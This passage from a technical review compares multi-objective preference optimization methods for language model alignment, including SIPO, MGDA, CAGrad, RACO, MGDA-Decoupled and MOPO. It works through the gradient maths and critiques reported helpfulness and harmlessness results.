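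Removing the refinement step lowered the fronts, and replacing the filter with random selection lowered them more. On HelpSteer, the version without the filter fell below plain MOD at some weightings. Li and colleagues also varied the pairs used in the last step, and repeating the original conflicting labels gave the worst results. Training on the new response against only the preferred original worked about as well as full SIPO on BeaverTails but less well on HelpSteer, perhaps because the policy partly lost the original preference.

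To test whether SIPO's gain came simply from training on the model's own fresh responses, Li and colleagues also applied it to pairs that did not conflict. It brought no improvement and sometimes did worse than MOD. The benefit therefore seems to depend on resolving conflicts, although the tests cover only two objectives at a time, models of 7 billion parameters and a single round of generation.

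The new responses are not always better on every objective. On HelpSteer, they improved in both correctness and verbosity according to separate reward models. On BeaverTails, the chosen responses were on average much more harmless than either original response, but scored 0.4 lower for helpfulness than the more helpful original. The filter relies on policies trained on the same noisy labels, so it can pass responses that do not meet its standard.

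Some conflicts have no such response. If either original already lies on the true Pareto front, then by definition nothing beats it on every objective. In the phishing example, a refusal can be improved by offering lawful help. In the home address example, any response that withholds the address is less useful to the person asking, and any response that gives it is less safe than a refusal. SIPO's new labels also don't indicate how to choose between A and B. The policies still differ only because each was first trained on its own objective, using the conflicting labels.

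## Choosing an update direction when gradients conflict

On a single conflicting pair, the two objectives' DPO gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so any update that lowers one loss raises the other. The gradients summed over a batch of many pairs are rarely exact opposites, so some update may lower both losses, even when a step along the weighted gradient would raise one of them. The methods below search for such an update without changing the labels or losses.

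### A weighted step that makes one objective worse

In a two-parameter example, the helpfulness loss has gradient $g_1 = (8, 2)$ and the harmlessness loss has gradient $g_2 = (-2, 2)$ at the current parameters. Each training step changes the parameters by $-\eta d$, where $d$ is the update direction and $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the step is small, loss $i$ falls by about $\eta \, g_i^\top d$.

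DPO loss weighting with equal weights averages the two gradients, giving the update direction $d = (3, 2)$. The helpfulness gradient dominates this average because it is almost three times as long as the harmlessness gradient. At $\eta = 0.01$, a step along $d$ lowers the helpfulness loss by 0.28 but raises the harmlessness loss by 0.02, whereas a step along $(0, 2)$ would lower both by 0.04. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (Liu et al., 2021) describes gradients as conflicting when, as here, their average has a negative inner product with one objective's gradient.

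The weighted step is reasonable in itself, since it lowers the equally weighted loss by 0.13, compared with 0.04 for the step that helps both objectives. The argument for using the step that helps both is that many weighted steps in a row may neglect one objective or stall where the losses have very different slopes.

### Pareto-critical points

A parameter setting is Pareto critical, or Pareto stationary, if no direction lowers every loss to first order. Equivalently, there are non-negative numbers $\lambda_i$ that sum to one and satisfy $\sum_i \lambda_i \nabla \mathcal{L}_i = 0$. With two objectives, this means the gradients point in opposite directions or at least one is zero.

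Sener and Koltun (2018) point out in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* that every Pareto-optimal point is Pareto critical, but a Pareto-critical point may not be Pareto optimal. Suppose the losses are $\mathcal{L}_1 = \theta_1^2$ and $\mathcal{L}_2 = \theta_2^2$. Every point with $\theta_1 = 0$ is Pareto critical because the first gradient vanishes there, yet if $\theta_2 \neq 0$, moving it to zero would lower the second loss without raising the first. Criticality is also a local property, so much better parameters may exist elsewhere. And because it concerns only the training losses, a model can be Pareto critical for its DPO losses while another policy achieves higher reward on every objective.

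### Multiple-gradient descent

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Désidéri proposed in 2012, finds the shortest vector that a weighted average of the gradients can produce:

$$\min_{\lambda} \Big\| \sum_i \lambda_i g_i \Big\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lambda_i \ge 0, \;\; \sum_i \lambda_i = 1$$

If the shortest vector is zero, the point is Pareto critical and training stops. Otherwise, a small enough step along it lowers every loss. Among directions of equal length, it also gives the largest improvement on the objective that improves least. In the example, the solution is $\lambda = (0.2, 0.8)$, which gives $(0, 2)$.

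MGDA computes these coefficients from the gradients alone, so it cannot take the user's weights into account. It stops at the first Pareto-critical point it reaches, and *Pareto Navigation Gradient Descent* (2021) notes that this point depends on where training starts. MGDA also tends to favor the objective with the shortest gradient, which may already be nearly solved. When Liu and colleagues trained an image classifier with 500 labeled images and two auxiliary losses, adding MGDA cut its accuracy from 67% to 49% because the updates neglected the main classification loss.

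### Conflict-averse gradient descent

Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), Liu and colleagues' own method, keeps the update close to a main gradient $g_0$:

$$\max_{d} \; \min_i \; g_i^\top d \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|d - g_0\| \le c\,\|g_0\|$$

It maximizes the worst-case improvement over directions inside a ball around $g_0$, and the constant $c$ sets the ball's radius. At $c = 0$ the method is ordinary gradient descent, and as $c$ grows without limit its direction approaches MGDA's. The table compares the three updates in the example at $\eta = 0.01$.

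| Update | Direction | Helpfulness loss | Harmlessness loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally weighted gradient | (3, 2) | −0.28 | +0.02 |
| MGDA | (0, 2) | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| CAGrad, $c = 0.4$ | (1.98, 3.02) | −0.22 | −0.02 |

With CAGrad, the helpfulness gain is a fifth smaller, but the update no longer harms the other objective. Liu and colleagues set $g_0$ to the plain average of the gradients and left other choices to future work. Using the user's weighted gradient as $g_0$ instead makes the update depend on the user's weights again.

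### RACO, step by step

Chen and colleagues made that substitution in RACO, which they presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Each training step runs as follows:

1. **Losses.** Sample a batch of preference pairs and compute one DPO loss $\mathcal{L}_i$ per objective, using that objective's labels.
2. **Gradients.** Compute each loss's gradient $g_i$ separately.
3. **Weighted gradient.** Form $g_0 = \sum_i w_i g_i$ with the user's weights. DPO loss weighting would update the model along this vector.
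4. **Correction weights.** Find non-negative weights $p$ that sum to one and minimize $G_p^\top g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\|G_p\|$, where $G_p = \sum_i p_i g_i$. This is CAGrad's problem restated with one unknown per objective instead of one per model parameter. For two objectives it has a closed-form solution.
5. **Clipping.** Replace each $p_i$ with $\tilde p_i = \min(p_i, w_i)$ and form $\tilde G = \sum_i \tilde p_i g_i$.
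6. **Update.** Move the parameters by $-\eta\big(g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\tilde G / \|\tilde G\|\big)$, or by $-\eta g_0$ if $\tilde G$ is zero.

Without clipping, which is the new part, the correction can put most of its weight on an objective that the user cares little about. In a small example from Chen and colleagues, the user's weights are 0.05 and 0.95 but the correction weights are 0.69 and 0.31, so the correction points partly against the weighted gradient. Clipping changes the correction weights to 0.05 and 0.31, which makes the correction almost parallel to the weighted gradient.

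An objective can still count for more than its assigned importance after clipping, contrary to what Chen and colleagues say, because step 6 rescales $\tilde G$ to a fixed length. Only the ratio of the clipped weights matters, so weights of 0.05 and 0.31 still give the first objective 14% of the correction. Clipping has no effect on the update when the correction is most one-sided, with weights of 0 and 1. This is the case in the two-parameter example, where RACO makes the same update as unclipped CAGrad.

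### What the theorems guarantee

The convergence theorem concerns the weighted loss $\mathcal{L}_w = \sum_i w_i \mathcal{L}_i$. It assumes that each $\mathcal{L}_i$ is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most $\ell_i$ times the distance moved. With $\ell_w = \sum_i w_i \ell_i$, a fixed learning rate $0 < \eta \le 1/\ell_w$ and $0 \le c < 1$, any point at which training settles is both a critical point of $\mathcal{L}_w$ and Pareto critical. If $m_T$ is the length of the shortest weighted gradient in the first $T$ steps, then

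$$m_T^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{1-c^2} \cdot \frac{\mathcal{L}_w(\theta_0)}{\eta\,T}$$

MGDA's shortest vector is never longer than the weighted gradient, so the same bound applies to it. The vector is zero at a Pareto-critical point.

The theorem shows that the correction does not prevent convergence, but not that it helps. The proof uses only the fact that the correction is shorter than the weighted gradient and so can't reverse it. An equally short correction in a random direction would have the same guarantee. The bound is also tightest at $c = 0$, where RACO reduces to loss weighting. It is 1.2 times as large at $c = 0.4$ and 2.8 times as large at $c = 0.8$, the smallest and largest values Chen and colleagues chose for their models.

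The acceleration result covers two objectives with positive weights, $c > 0$ and $\eta < 1/\ell_w$. Let $\rho_t$ be the cosine of the angle between the weighted gradient and the unclipped correction, and $\tilde\rho_t$ the same quantity for the clipped one. With $\kappa = \eta\,\ell_w$, which is below 1, a step whose correction has cosine $\rho$ lowers $\mathcal{L}_w$ by at least

$$\eta\,\|g_0\|^2 \Big[\, 1 - \tfrac{\kappa}{2}(1 + c^2) + c\,(1 - \kappa)\,\rho \,\Big]$$

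This guarantee grows with $\rho$, and Chen and colleagues prove that $\tilde\rho_t$ is never smaller than $\rho_t$. If the two gradients do not lie on one line, both correction weights are positive and $p \ne w$, then $\tilde\rho_t$ is strictly larger, and a single step with clipping has greater guaranteed progress than one with unclipped CAGrad. This result does not compare clipping with loss weighting.

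Both theorems assume exact gradients, but training estimates them from small random batches, and Chen and colleagues state that they have no theorem for that case. *Three-Way Trade-Off in Multi-Objective Learning* (2023) explains that computing MGDA's coefficients from batches biases them. For instance, if two objectives have the same true gradient, the shortest-vector rule gives more weight to whichever estimate is shorter. RACO also computes its correction weights from noisy gradients, although its update can stray only a limited distance from the weighted gradient.

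### What the correction changes

RACO and loss weighting both move toward critical points of $\mathcal{L}_w$, so RACO's correction can change only the path, the speed, or which of several critical points training reaches. The last possibility doesn't apply to a policy flexible enough to fit any consistent set of rewards, because each DPO loss is convex in the policy's implicit rewards and the weighted loss therefore has no inferior local minimum. A real network can have many critical points because its outputs depend on its parameters in a complicated way, but the theorem doesn't show that RACO favors the better ones.

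Chen and colleagues' small example isolates the path and the speed. It has two prompts with two responses each, and the objectives disagree on both. The losses after 100 steps were:

| Method | First loss | Second loss | Weighted loss | First-objective weight that would make these losses optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weighted descent | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| CAGrad | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
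| CAGrad with clipping | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.11 |

The last column follows from the losses, because the best policy on a fully conflicting pair prefers each response with a probability equal to the weight of the objective that favors it. The user assigned the first objective a weight of 0.05. Plain descent nearly reached that trade-off, while the corrected methods behaved as if the weight were two to three times larger. The clipped version was ahead after a single step, with a weighted loss of 0.39 against 0.42 for plain descent, but mainly because its correction was almost parallel to the weighted gradient and made the step longer.

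Fine-tuning usually stops well before convergence, so this shift may persist in the finished model. It moves the model along the Pareto front toward a more balanced trade-off rather than improving the front itself. Distinguishing these two effects requires results at several weightings of the objectives.

### RACO on summaries and safety

Chen and colleagues provide such results for weights of 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8. They used loss weighting and AMoPO as baselines but did not run MODPO or PPO. For summarization, they trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Human raters supplied the quality labels, and the shorter summary was always labeled more concise. The two labels conflicted on 60% of the pairs.

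The evaluation used 2,000 held-out pairs and measured how strongly the policy favored the winner on each objective, as the average of $\sigma(\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x))$. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8 on Qwen, the baselines generally improved the favored objective at the expense of the other, while RACO improved both. RACO's fronts were the outermost on both models. On a fully conflicting pair, however, the two scores add up to one, so any gain in their sum must come from the other 40% of pairs, where the labels don't disagree. RACO may have learned those pairs better, but this test can't show that it resolved a disagreement over a particular pair.

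In a second summarization task, the competing objectives were quality and faithfulness to the original post. Here the models generated new summaries for 2,000 test posts, and two automatic judges scored them. RACO again had the better Pareto front on both models, most clearly at weights of 0.2 and 0.8.

For safety, Chen and colleagues trained instruction-tuned and base versions of Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B on BeaverTails comparisons, after first fine-tuning the base versions to answer questions. They scored the responses with BeaverTails' own reward and cost models. RACO achieved better trade-offs overall, but at high harmlessness weights its responses were slightly less harmless than the baselines' and much more helpful. The reverse happened in an example at a helpfulness weight of 0.8, where a user announced a plan to break someone's bicycle brakes. The AMoPO model's response called it a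 great plan, while the RACO model's response told the user not to do it. Both patterns would fit if RACO pulls uneven weights toward balance, so part of its apparent advantage at a given weight may come from moving along the trade-off front rather than improving it.

GPT-5.1 also compared RACO's responses with each baseline's, with instructions to put harmlessness first:

| Helpfulness weight | RACO's win rates, instruction-tuned Gemma | RACO's win rates, base Gemma |
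|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% and 47% | 59% and 71% |
| 0.8 | 55% and 64% | 70% and 77% |

Each cell gives the results against the two baselines. On Qwen, the win rates at these weights ranged from 49% to 66%. All the reported percentages are multiples of 1/166, which suggests a test of only 83 prompts, with ties counted as half or each comparison made twice. With 83 prompts, a win rate between about 39% and 61% is consistent with the two methods being equally good, and roughly two thirds of the win rates fall in that range.

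In the ablations, clipping improved scores on held-out pairs when the weights were uneven but had little effect at a weight of 0.5. Chen and colleagues chose $c$ separately for different models, from 0.4 for the instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models to 0.8 for the base models.

### MGDA-Decoupled and the case against fixed weights

RACO is designed to respect the user's weights, but Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026) argue in *MGDA-Decoupled* that fixed weights can be unfair. A model has limited capacity, and a weighted sum may direct it toward objectives that are easy to learn, well represented in the data or close to what the model already does. An objective that matters mainly to a minority of annotators can then be neglected even when its weight is nominally equal.

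In the two-parameter example, suppose four objectives all have the helpfulness gradient $(8, 2)$ and harmlessness is the fifth. Equal weights now produce the direction $(6, 2)$, which raises the harmlessness loss by 0.08 instead of 0.02. MGDA still produces $(0, 2)$, because repeating a gradient does not change the shortest vector. A developer therefore can't shift MGDA's direction toward an objective by splitting it into several similar ones.

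Ordinary MGDA's preference for short gradients remains a problem, and Vári-Kakas and colleagues address it by dividing each gradient by its loss before computing the coefficients:

$$\min_{\lambda} \Big\| \sum_i \lambda_i \frac{g_i}{\mathcal{L}_i} \Big\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lambda_i \ge 0, \;\; \sum_i \lambda_i = 1$$

The update then applies the coefficients $\lambda_i$ to the original gradients $g_i$, giving $\sum_i \lambda_i g_i$. The ratio $\mathcal{L}_i / \|g_i\|$ is a rough estimate of the distance to an objective's optimum, and objectives that seem further from their optima get larger coefficients.

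The estimate assumes that every loss can fall to about zero, which isn't true when preferences are noisy. If raters prefer the same response only 62% of the time, the average DPO loss starts at 0.69 and cannot go below 0.66, so the objective will appear far from its minimum even when it has reached it.

Applying the coefficients to vectors other than those used to compute them also loses MGDA's guarantee. With losses of 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness in the original example, the coefficients are 0.51 and 0.49 and the update is about $(3.1, 2)$. This update raises the harmlessness loss by 0.02, as equal weighting did. When the losses are equal, as they are at the start of DPO, the method matches ordinary MGDA and the guarantee holds.

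In a toy problem with two parameters and a shared optimum, MGDA-Decoupled came within 0.01 of the optimum in 265 steps. Equal weighting took 1,201 steps, and ordinary MGDA stalled. Both losses can reach zero at that optimum, so the problem satisfies the assumption behind the distance estimate and contains no real trade-off.

Vári-Kakas and colleagues then trained Gemma-2-2b-it and Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, with separate preference pairs for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. GPT-4o compared each model's responses with the dataset's highest-rated response to the same prompt. The table shows overall wins minus losses in percentage points. Group DRO raises the weight of objectives with high training loss, and MGDA-Normalised scales every gradient to the same length.

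| Method | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 13.8 | −64.1 |
| DPO on the sum of the four ratings | 14.6 | −62.3 |
| Equal weights | 14.8 | −60.1 |
| Group DRO | 15.3 | −60.9 |
| MGDA-Normalised | 14.4 | −60.1 |
| MGDA-Decoupled | 16.0 | −59.4 |

MGDA-Decoupled leads equal weighting by 1.2 points on Gemma and 0.7 on Qwen. It is ahead on all four objectives for both models, by 0.3 to 1.4 points. Vári-Kakas and colleagues tested significance only against the starting model, so these leads could be due to chance. On the objective where each model does worst, the lead is only 0.4 points on Gemma and 0.3 on Qwen, though it should be largest there if fairness were the main benefit.

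Vári-Kakas and colleagues acknowledge that UltraFeedback is a mild test because its objectives overlap and none of them is harmlessness. Larger gains are possible where objectives oppose each other, but even then a developer could not ask the method for 80% harmlessness. Choosing which objectives to include is still a value judgment, and MGDA-Decoupled removes the weights the developer could use to correct it.

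### The cost of one gradient per objective

Loss weighting can add up the losses and run one backward pass, the computation that turns a loss into a gradient. RACO and MGDA-Decoupled need each gradient separately, so they run one backward pass per objective. Sener and Koltun estimate that this roughly multiplies training time by the number of objectives when all of them use the same examples. A backward pass takes about twice as much work as a forward pass, so if the objectives share a forward pass, a training step takes about as much work as five forward passes for two objectives and nine for four, compared with three for loss weighting.

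If each objective has its own preference pairs, loss weighting must also process all of them, so combining the gradients adds little computation. Vári-Kakas and colleagues found that solving for the coefficients took negligible time with four objectives. The extra memory is substantial, however, because each stored gradient is as large as the model. For 8 billion parameters at two bytes each, that is 16 gigabytes per objective.

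Earlier work outside language-model alignment suggests that the extra effort may not be worthwhile. Kurin, De Palma et al. (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, found that summing the losses, with standard regularization, matched or beat specialized optimizers on popular supervised and reinforcement learning tasks. They suggest that many of these optimizers work partly as regularizers. Chen et al. and Vári-Kakas et al. both ran the summed loss with the same general training settings as their own methods, so a better-tuned baseline might close the gap in either experiment.

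## Setting minimum levels for some objectives instead of weights

A developer can also describe a trade-off by setting a minimum level for one objective and maximizing another. With helpfulness as the primary objective and harmlessness as the secondary one, the policy solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_1(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_2(x,y)\big] \ge b$$

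where $b$ is the required level. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, prefer this form because it is hard to say what a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.4 on safety means in practice.

A minimum level is easier to state than a weight when the objective has natural units or a known baseline. A developer may need summaries of at most 50 words, or a new model no less safe than the current one, without knowing which weights would produce either. A weight is easier when nobody knows what is attainable, because no model can meet a level set too high, and a level set too low has no effect. Levels are also of little help when the objective is a raw reward-model score, since a minimum score of 2.3 is as hard to interpret as a weight of 0.6.

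The constraint applies to an average over prompts and responses. If 95% of prompts are harmless, a policy that complies with every dangerous request can still meet a 95% safety requirement.

### From a constraint to a weight

The standard way to solve such a problem is to add $\lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[r_2] - b)$ to the objective, where the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ acts as a price on the secondary objective. For a fixed $\lambda$, the level $b$ only adds a constant, so the best policy is

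$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_1(x,y) + \lambda\, r_2(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Dividing the numerator and denominator by $1+\lambda$ gives a weighted sum with weights $\frac{1}{1+\lambda}$ and $\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$ and a KL coefficient of $\frac{\beta}{1+\lambda}$. Training raises $\lambda$ while the policy is below the minimum level and lowers $\lambda$, to zero if necessary, while the policy is above it.

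Suppose the reference model gives a full answer 80% of the time and refuses 20% of the time. A full answer earns 1 point of helpfulness, a refusal earns 1 point of harmlessness, and $\beta = 0.5$. Without a constraint, the optimal policy refuses 3% of the time. Requiring a harmlessness of at least 0.5 gives $\lambda = 1.69$, which is equivalent to weights of 0.37 on helpfulness and 0.63 on harmlessness with a KL coefficient of 0.19. If the reference model had split its responses evenly, the same requirement would have given equal weights. In both cases the requirement means refusing at least half the time, but the weights needed to meet it depend on the reference model.

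*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) proves that with the right $\lambda$, the constrained problem becomes an unconstrained one. It first searches for this $\lambda$, then trains the policy. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) instead repeatedly relabels the preference pairs using the combined reward for the current $\lambda$, trains with DPO, and adjusts $\lambda$. Stepwise constrained alignment trains on one objective at a time.

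### How MOPO trains a policy

MOPO is Agnihotri and colleagues' method. An earlier version forms a chapter of a doctoral thesis by Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, and the paper appeared at ICML in 2026. It works as follows:

1. **Win rates.** MOPO replaces rewards with preference probabilities. Let $\mu$ be the policy that supplies the responses used for comparison. The primary score $p(y)$ is the average probability that a rater prefers $y$ to a response from $\mu$, and $q_k(y)$ is the same quantity for secondary objective $k$. Responses from $\mu$ itself average 0.5.
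2. **Constrained problem.** The policy maximizes its average $p$ minus the KL penalty, while keeping each average $q_k$ at or above $b_k$.
3. **Ratios.** The unknown becomes $\rho(y) = \pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. The policy's average score equals the reference model's average of $\rho(y)$ times the score, so recorded responses suffice to estimate it.
4. **Closed form.** For given multipliers, the optimal ratio is proportional to $\exp\big((p(y) + \sum_k \lambda_k q_k(y))/\beta\big)$.
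5. **Cautious estimates.** Estimates from limited data can make a policy seem to meet a level that it misses. MOPO therefore considers all reweightings of the data within a KL divergence of $\epsilon$ and takes the lowest resulting estimate of each secondary level.
6. **Multipliers.** Each $\lambda_k$ rises if the cautious estimate is below $b_k$ and falls otherwise.
7. **Fitting the model.** The language model maximizes the average of $\rho(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)$ over recorded responses. This is supervised fine-tuning in which each response counts in proportion to its ratio.

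Training updates the multipliers and the model together in small steps. With the paper's $\beta = 0.08$, raising a response's combined score by 0.2 multiplies its influence on the fit by about 12.

*On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the same exponential form and then fits a model to the result, but it fixes the weights in advance. MOPO's main addition is the search for the weights.

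### The practical algorithm

In practice, Agnihotri and colleagues compute $b$ during training instead of asking the developer for it. Every 500 steps, they replace the reference model with a recent version of the policy and set each required level to 99.95% of what that version achieved. Over 10,000 steps, these allowances allow a total drop of about 1%, so the rule in effect improves the primary objective without letting the others fall much. Changing the reference model also weakens the KL penalty. If each of the 20 stages reached its optimum with the same scores and multipliers, the result would match a single stage with $\beta = 0.004$.

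Two of the published formulas would weaken the constraint if implemented as written. The first omits the requirement that the ratios average 1. At $\beta = 0.08$ and $\lambda = 0$, it assigns a ratio of 191 to a response that wins half its comparisons. The estimated levels of the secondary objectives would then far exceed 1, and every minimum would appear to be met, so the multipliers would fall to zero. Rescaling the ratios to average 1 would fix this.

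The second concerns the cautious estimate. If half the values being averaged are 0.2 and half are 0.8, their mean is 0.5, and the lowest estimate at the paper's setting of $\epsilon = 0.15$ is 0.34. But the training loss has the opposite sign inside its exponential, so it produces the highest estimate, 0.66. The ICML paper corrects this sign in the theoretical formula from Agnihotri's thesis but not in the training loss.

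Win rates can also rank policies differently from average rewards. Suppose the comparison response always has a reward of 0. A policy that always gets a reward of 1 wins 73% of the time. A policy that gets 4 half the time and −1 the other half has a higher average reward, 1.5, but wins only 63% of the time. Agnihotri and colleagues prove that the two rankings agree if a policy's reward differences have the same symmetric spread around their average, whatever that average is. Without that assumption, meeting a required win rate does not guarantee a particular average reward.

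### Do weighted sums miss parts of the front?

Agnihotri and colleagues claim that methods based on a combined reward cannot recover the full Pareto front. They illustrate this with two problems whose inputs $x$ and outputs $y$ are numbers between 0 and 1:

| Problem | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | $e^x + \sqrt{y} - y$ | $-\sin x - y^2$ |
| B | $(x+y)^2$ | $\log\frac{1+x}{1+y}$ |

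DPO missed large parts of the Pareto front whether it was trained on labels for the first reward, labels for the second, only the pairs on which both labels agreed, or labels generated from a weighted sum. Maximizing the first reward subject to a minimum on the second came close to the front, and so did MOPO.

The comparison favors the constrained solution, which used the true rewards, while DPO had to learn from noisy labels. A policy trained at one weighting also cannot be expected to cover a whole Pareto front, so the comparison should consider the trade-offs that can be reached by varying the weights.

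In problem A, outputs above 0.25 are worse on both rewards, so the front runs from 0 to 0.25. As the weight on the first reward rises from 0 to 1, the best output moves smoothly across this range, passing 0.15 at equal weights, so weighted sums can reach every point on the front.

Problem B seems to support the claim. For any single input, a weighted sum is always highest at an output of 0 or 1. At $x = 0$, no weighting selects an output of 0.5, which scores 0.25 on the first reward and −0.41 on the second. But a policy that picks 0 or 1 with equal probability averages 0.5 and −0.35, which is better on both. So an output of 0.5 is not on the front once policies can randomize, as language models do. If every response had to score at least −0.41 on the second reward, always outputting 0.5 would be the right choice, because an output of 1 scores only −0.69. MOPO constrains averages, so it would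 not enforce that requirement either.

The same reasoning applies generally. Write $J_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_i] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}]$ for the regularized value of objective $i$. If a new policy averages the probabilities of two others, its expected rewards are the averages of theirs, because expected reward is linear in the probabilities. Its KL divergence is at most their average, because KL divergence is convex. So for every objective, and for mixtures in any proportion,

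$$J_i\big(t\pi + (1-t)\pi'\big) \;\ge\; t\,J_i(\pi) + (1-t)\,J_i(\pi'), \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

The front of the values $J_1, \dots, J_n$ therefore cannot curve inward. At any point on the front, a flat surface can touch it with all attainable outcomes on one side, and the direction perpendicular to that surface gives non-negative weights for which the point is optimal. When the weights sum to one, $\pi_{\mathbf{w}}$ maximizes $\sum_i w_i J_i$, so every Pareto-optimal policy of the regularized problem is $\pi_{\mathbf{w}}$ for some $\mathbf{w}$. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) gives a similar result for reinforcement learning without the KL penalty, if policies can be random.

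MOPO's closed-form solution is the optimum for a weighted sum of win rates. In another test by Agnihotri and colleagues, two of the three responses were undominated, each better on one objective. MOPO gave these two equal probability. With a fixed reference model, its formula gives this result only when $\lambda = 1$, which weights the objectives equally.

The paper also proves that some existing methods are not Pareto optimal. It lists MODPO among them, but the proof concerns averaging the parameters of separately trained models, which MODPO does not do.

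### Where the argument stops holding

The convexity argument applies to the set of all possible policies, but a single network usually cannot represent the average of two policies exactly. The front it can reach may therefore have dents, with points that no weighting selects. A constraint could in principle select one of these points, but a method that searches for it through multipliers has the same limitation as weighted sums.

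Training can also stop before it reaches the optimum. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) shows that, to first order, a small KL-regularized step improves an objective only if, across the policy's current responses, its reward has a positive covariance with the weighted sum of rewards. Suppose two rewards have variances of 4 and 1 and a covariance of −1.5. With weights of 0.5 each, the second reward's covariance with the sum is −0.25, so the step makes it worse. This covariance can change sign as training alters the responses, even if the objectives do not conflict at the optimum.

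When the rewards are estimated, varying the weights traces the Pareto front of the estimated rewards, not the true ones. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) therefore guarantees only approximate Pareto optimality for rewards learned from preferences. The error bound grows with the estimation error and the range of weightings covered. The argument also requires a loss that targets the weighted sum of rewards, and weighting DPO losses does not meet this requirement.

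Even with perfect training, evenly spaced weights can produce very uneven trade-offs. Take the full answer and the refusal again, with equal reference probabilities and $\beta = 0.1$:

| Weight on helpfulness | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of full answers | 0.2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 99.8% |

Changing the weight in steps of 0.2, as in Zhou and colleagues' safety experiments, would skip all refusal rates between 12% and 88%. A developer who wants a refusal rate of at least 70% can set that minimum directly instead of searching for the weight that produces it.

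### MOPO on language models

Agnihotri and colleagues tested MOPO on chat responses and on summaries of Reddit posts, using five models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. For each pair of objectives, they treated the first as primary and constrained the second. The baselines included RiC, which fine-tunes a model on prompts that contain reward scores, and PARM, which uses a reward model to steer generation toward given preferences. The table shows normalized rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, averaged over five runs.

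| Method | phi-1.5 | OpenChat-3.5 | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Zephyr-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiC | 0.23, 0.21 | 0.40, 0.33 | 0.41, 0.47 | 0.44, 0.41 | 0.43, 0.46 |
| PARM | 0.28, 0.24 | 0.38, 0.37 | 0.40, 0.42 | 0.48, 0.47 | 0.45, 0.48 |
| MODPO | 0.21, 0.20 | 0.35, 0.33 | 0.32, 0.33 | 0.41, 0.39 | 0.35, 0.33 |
| DPO on agreeing pairs | 0.22, 0.19 | 0.28, 0.26 | 0.31, 0.30 | 0.32, 0.30 | 0.34, 0.38 |
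| MOPO | 0.29, 0.26 | 0.43, 0.41 | 0.48, 0.46 | 0.45, 0.47 | 0.53, 0.51 |

In all 20 combinations of five models and four pairs of objectives, MOPO scored higher than MODPO on both rewards. It beat PARM on both rewards in 14 combinations, and PARM matched or beat it on both in three. Many of MOPO's leads over PARM are smaller than the reported standard deviations, which range from 0.01 to 0.06.

The lead over MODPO is hard to interpret because the listed training settings for MODPO include a PPO step, which Zhou and colleagues' method does not have. The experiments also leave out reinforcement learning on a weighted sum because RiC had outperformed it in earlier work, so they do not test whether a constraint reaches trade-offs that weights miss. The responses were short, at 64 tokens for chat and 32 for summaries.

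With three objectives on Zephyr, MOPO scored higher than PARM on helpfulness (0.39 vs. 0.31) and humor (0.22 vs. 0.17) but lower on harmlessness (0.17 vs. 0.23). On phi-1.5, the smallest model, PARM scored higher than MOPO on all three. A variant of MOPO that replaces the multipliers with a penalty that grows steeply near the required level did slightly better than PARM on phi-1.5.

The length test most closely resembles how a developer would set explicit levels. Agnihotri and colleagues required Zephyr's responses to stay between a minimum and a maximum number of tokens. The average length fell within the range in every case, and helpfulness improved.

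## Training on the datasets one after another or mixed together

A developer can also fine-tune in stages, running ordinary DPO on one objective's dataset and then on the next, instead of mixing the datasets and training once, as DPO loss weighting does. Training in stages is convenient when comparisons for a new objective arrive after training has finished, or when the earlier data are no longer available. A common concern is that the second stage will undo the first. In theory, whether it does depends mostly on which model the second stage uses as its reference.

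### How successive stages add up

Suppose the first stage trains on reward $r_1$ with coefficient $\beta_1$ and reaches its optimum $\pi_1$. The second stage trains on $r_2$ with coefficient $\beta_2$ and takes $\pi_1$ as its reference. Its optimum is

$$\pi_2(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_1(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_2(x,y)}{\beta_2}\Big) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_1(x,y)}{\beta_1} + \frac{r_2(x,y)}{\beta_2}\Big)$$

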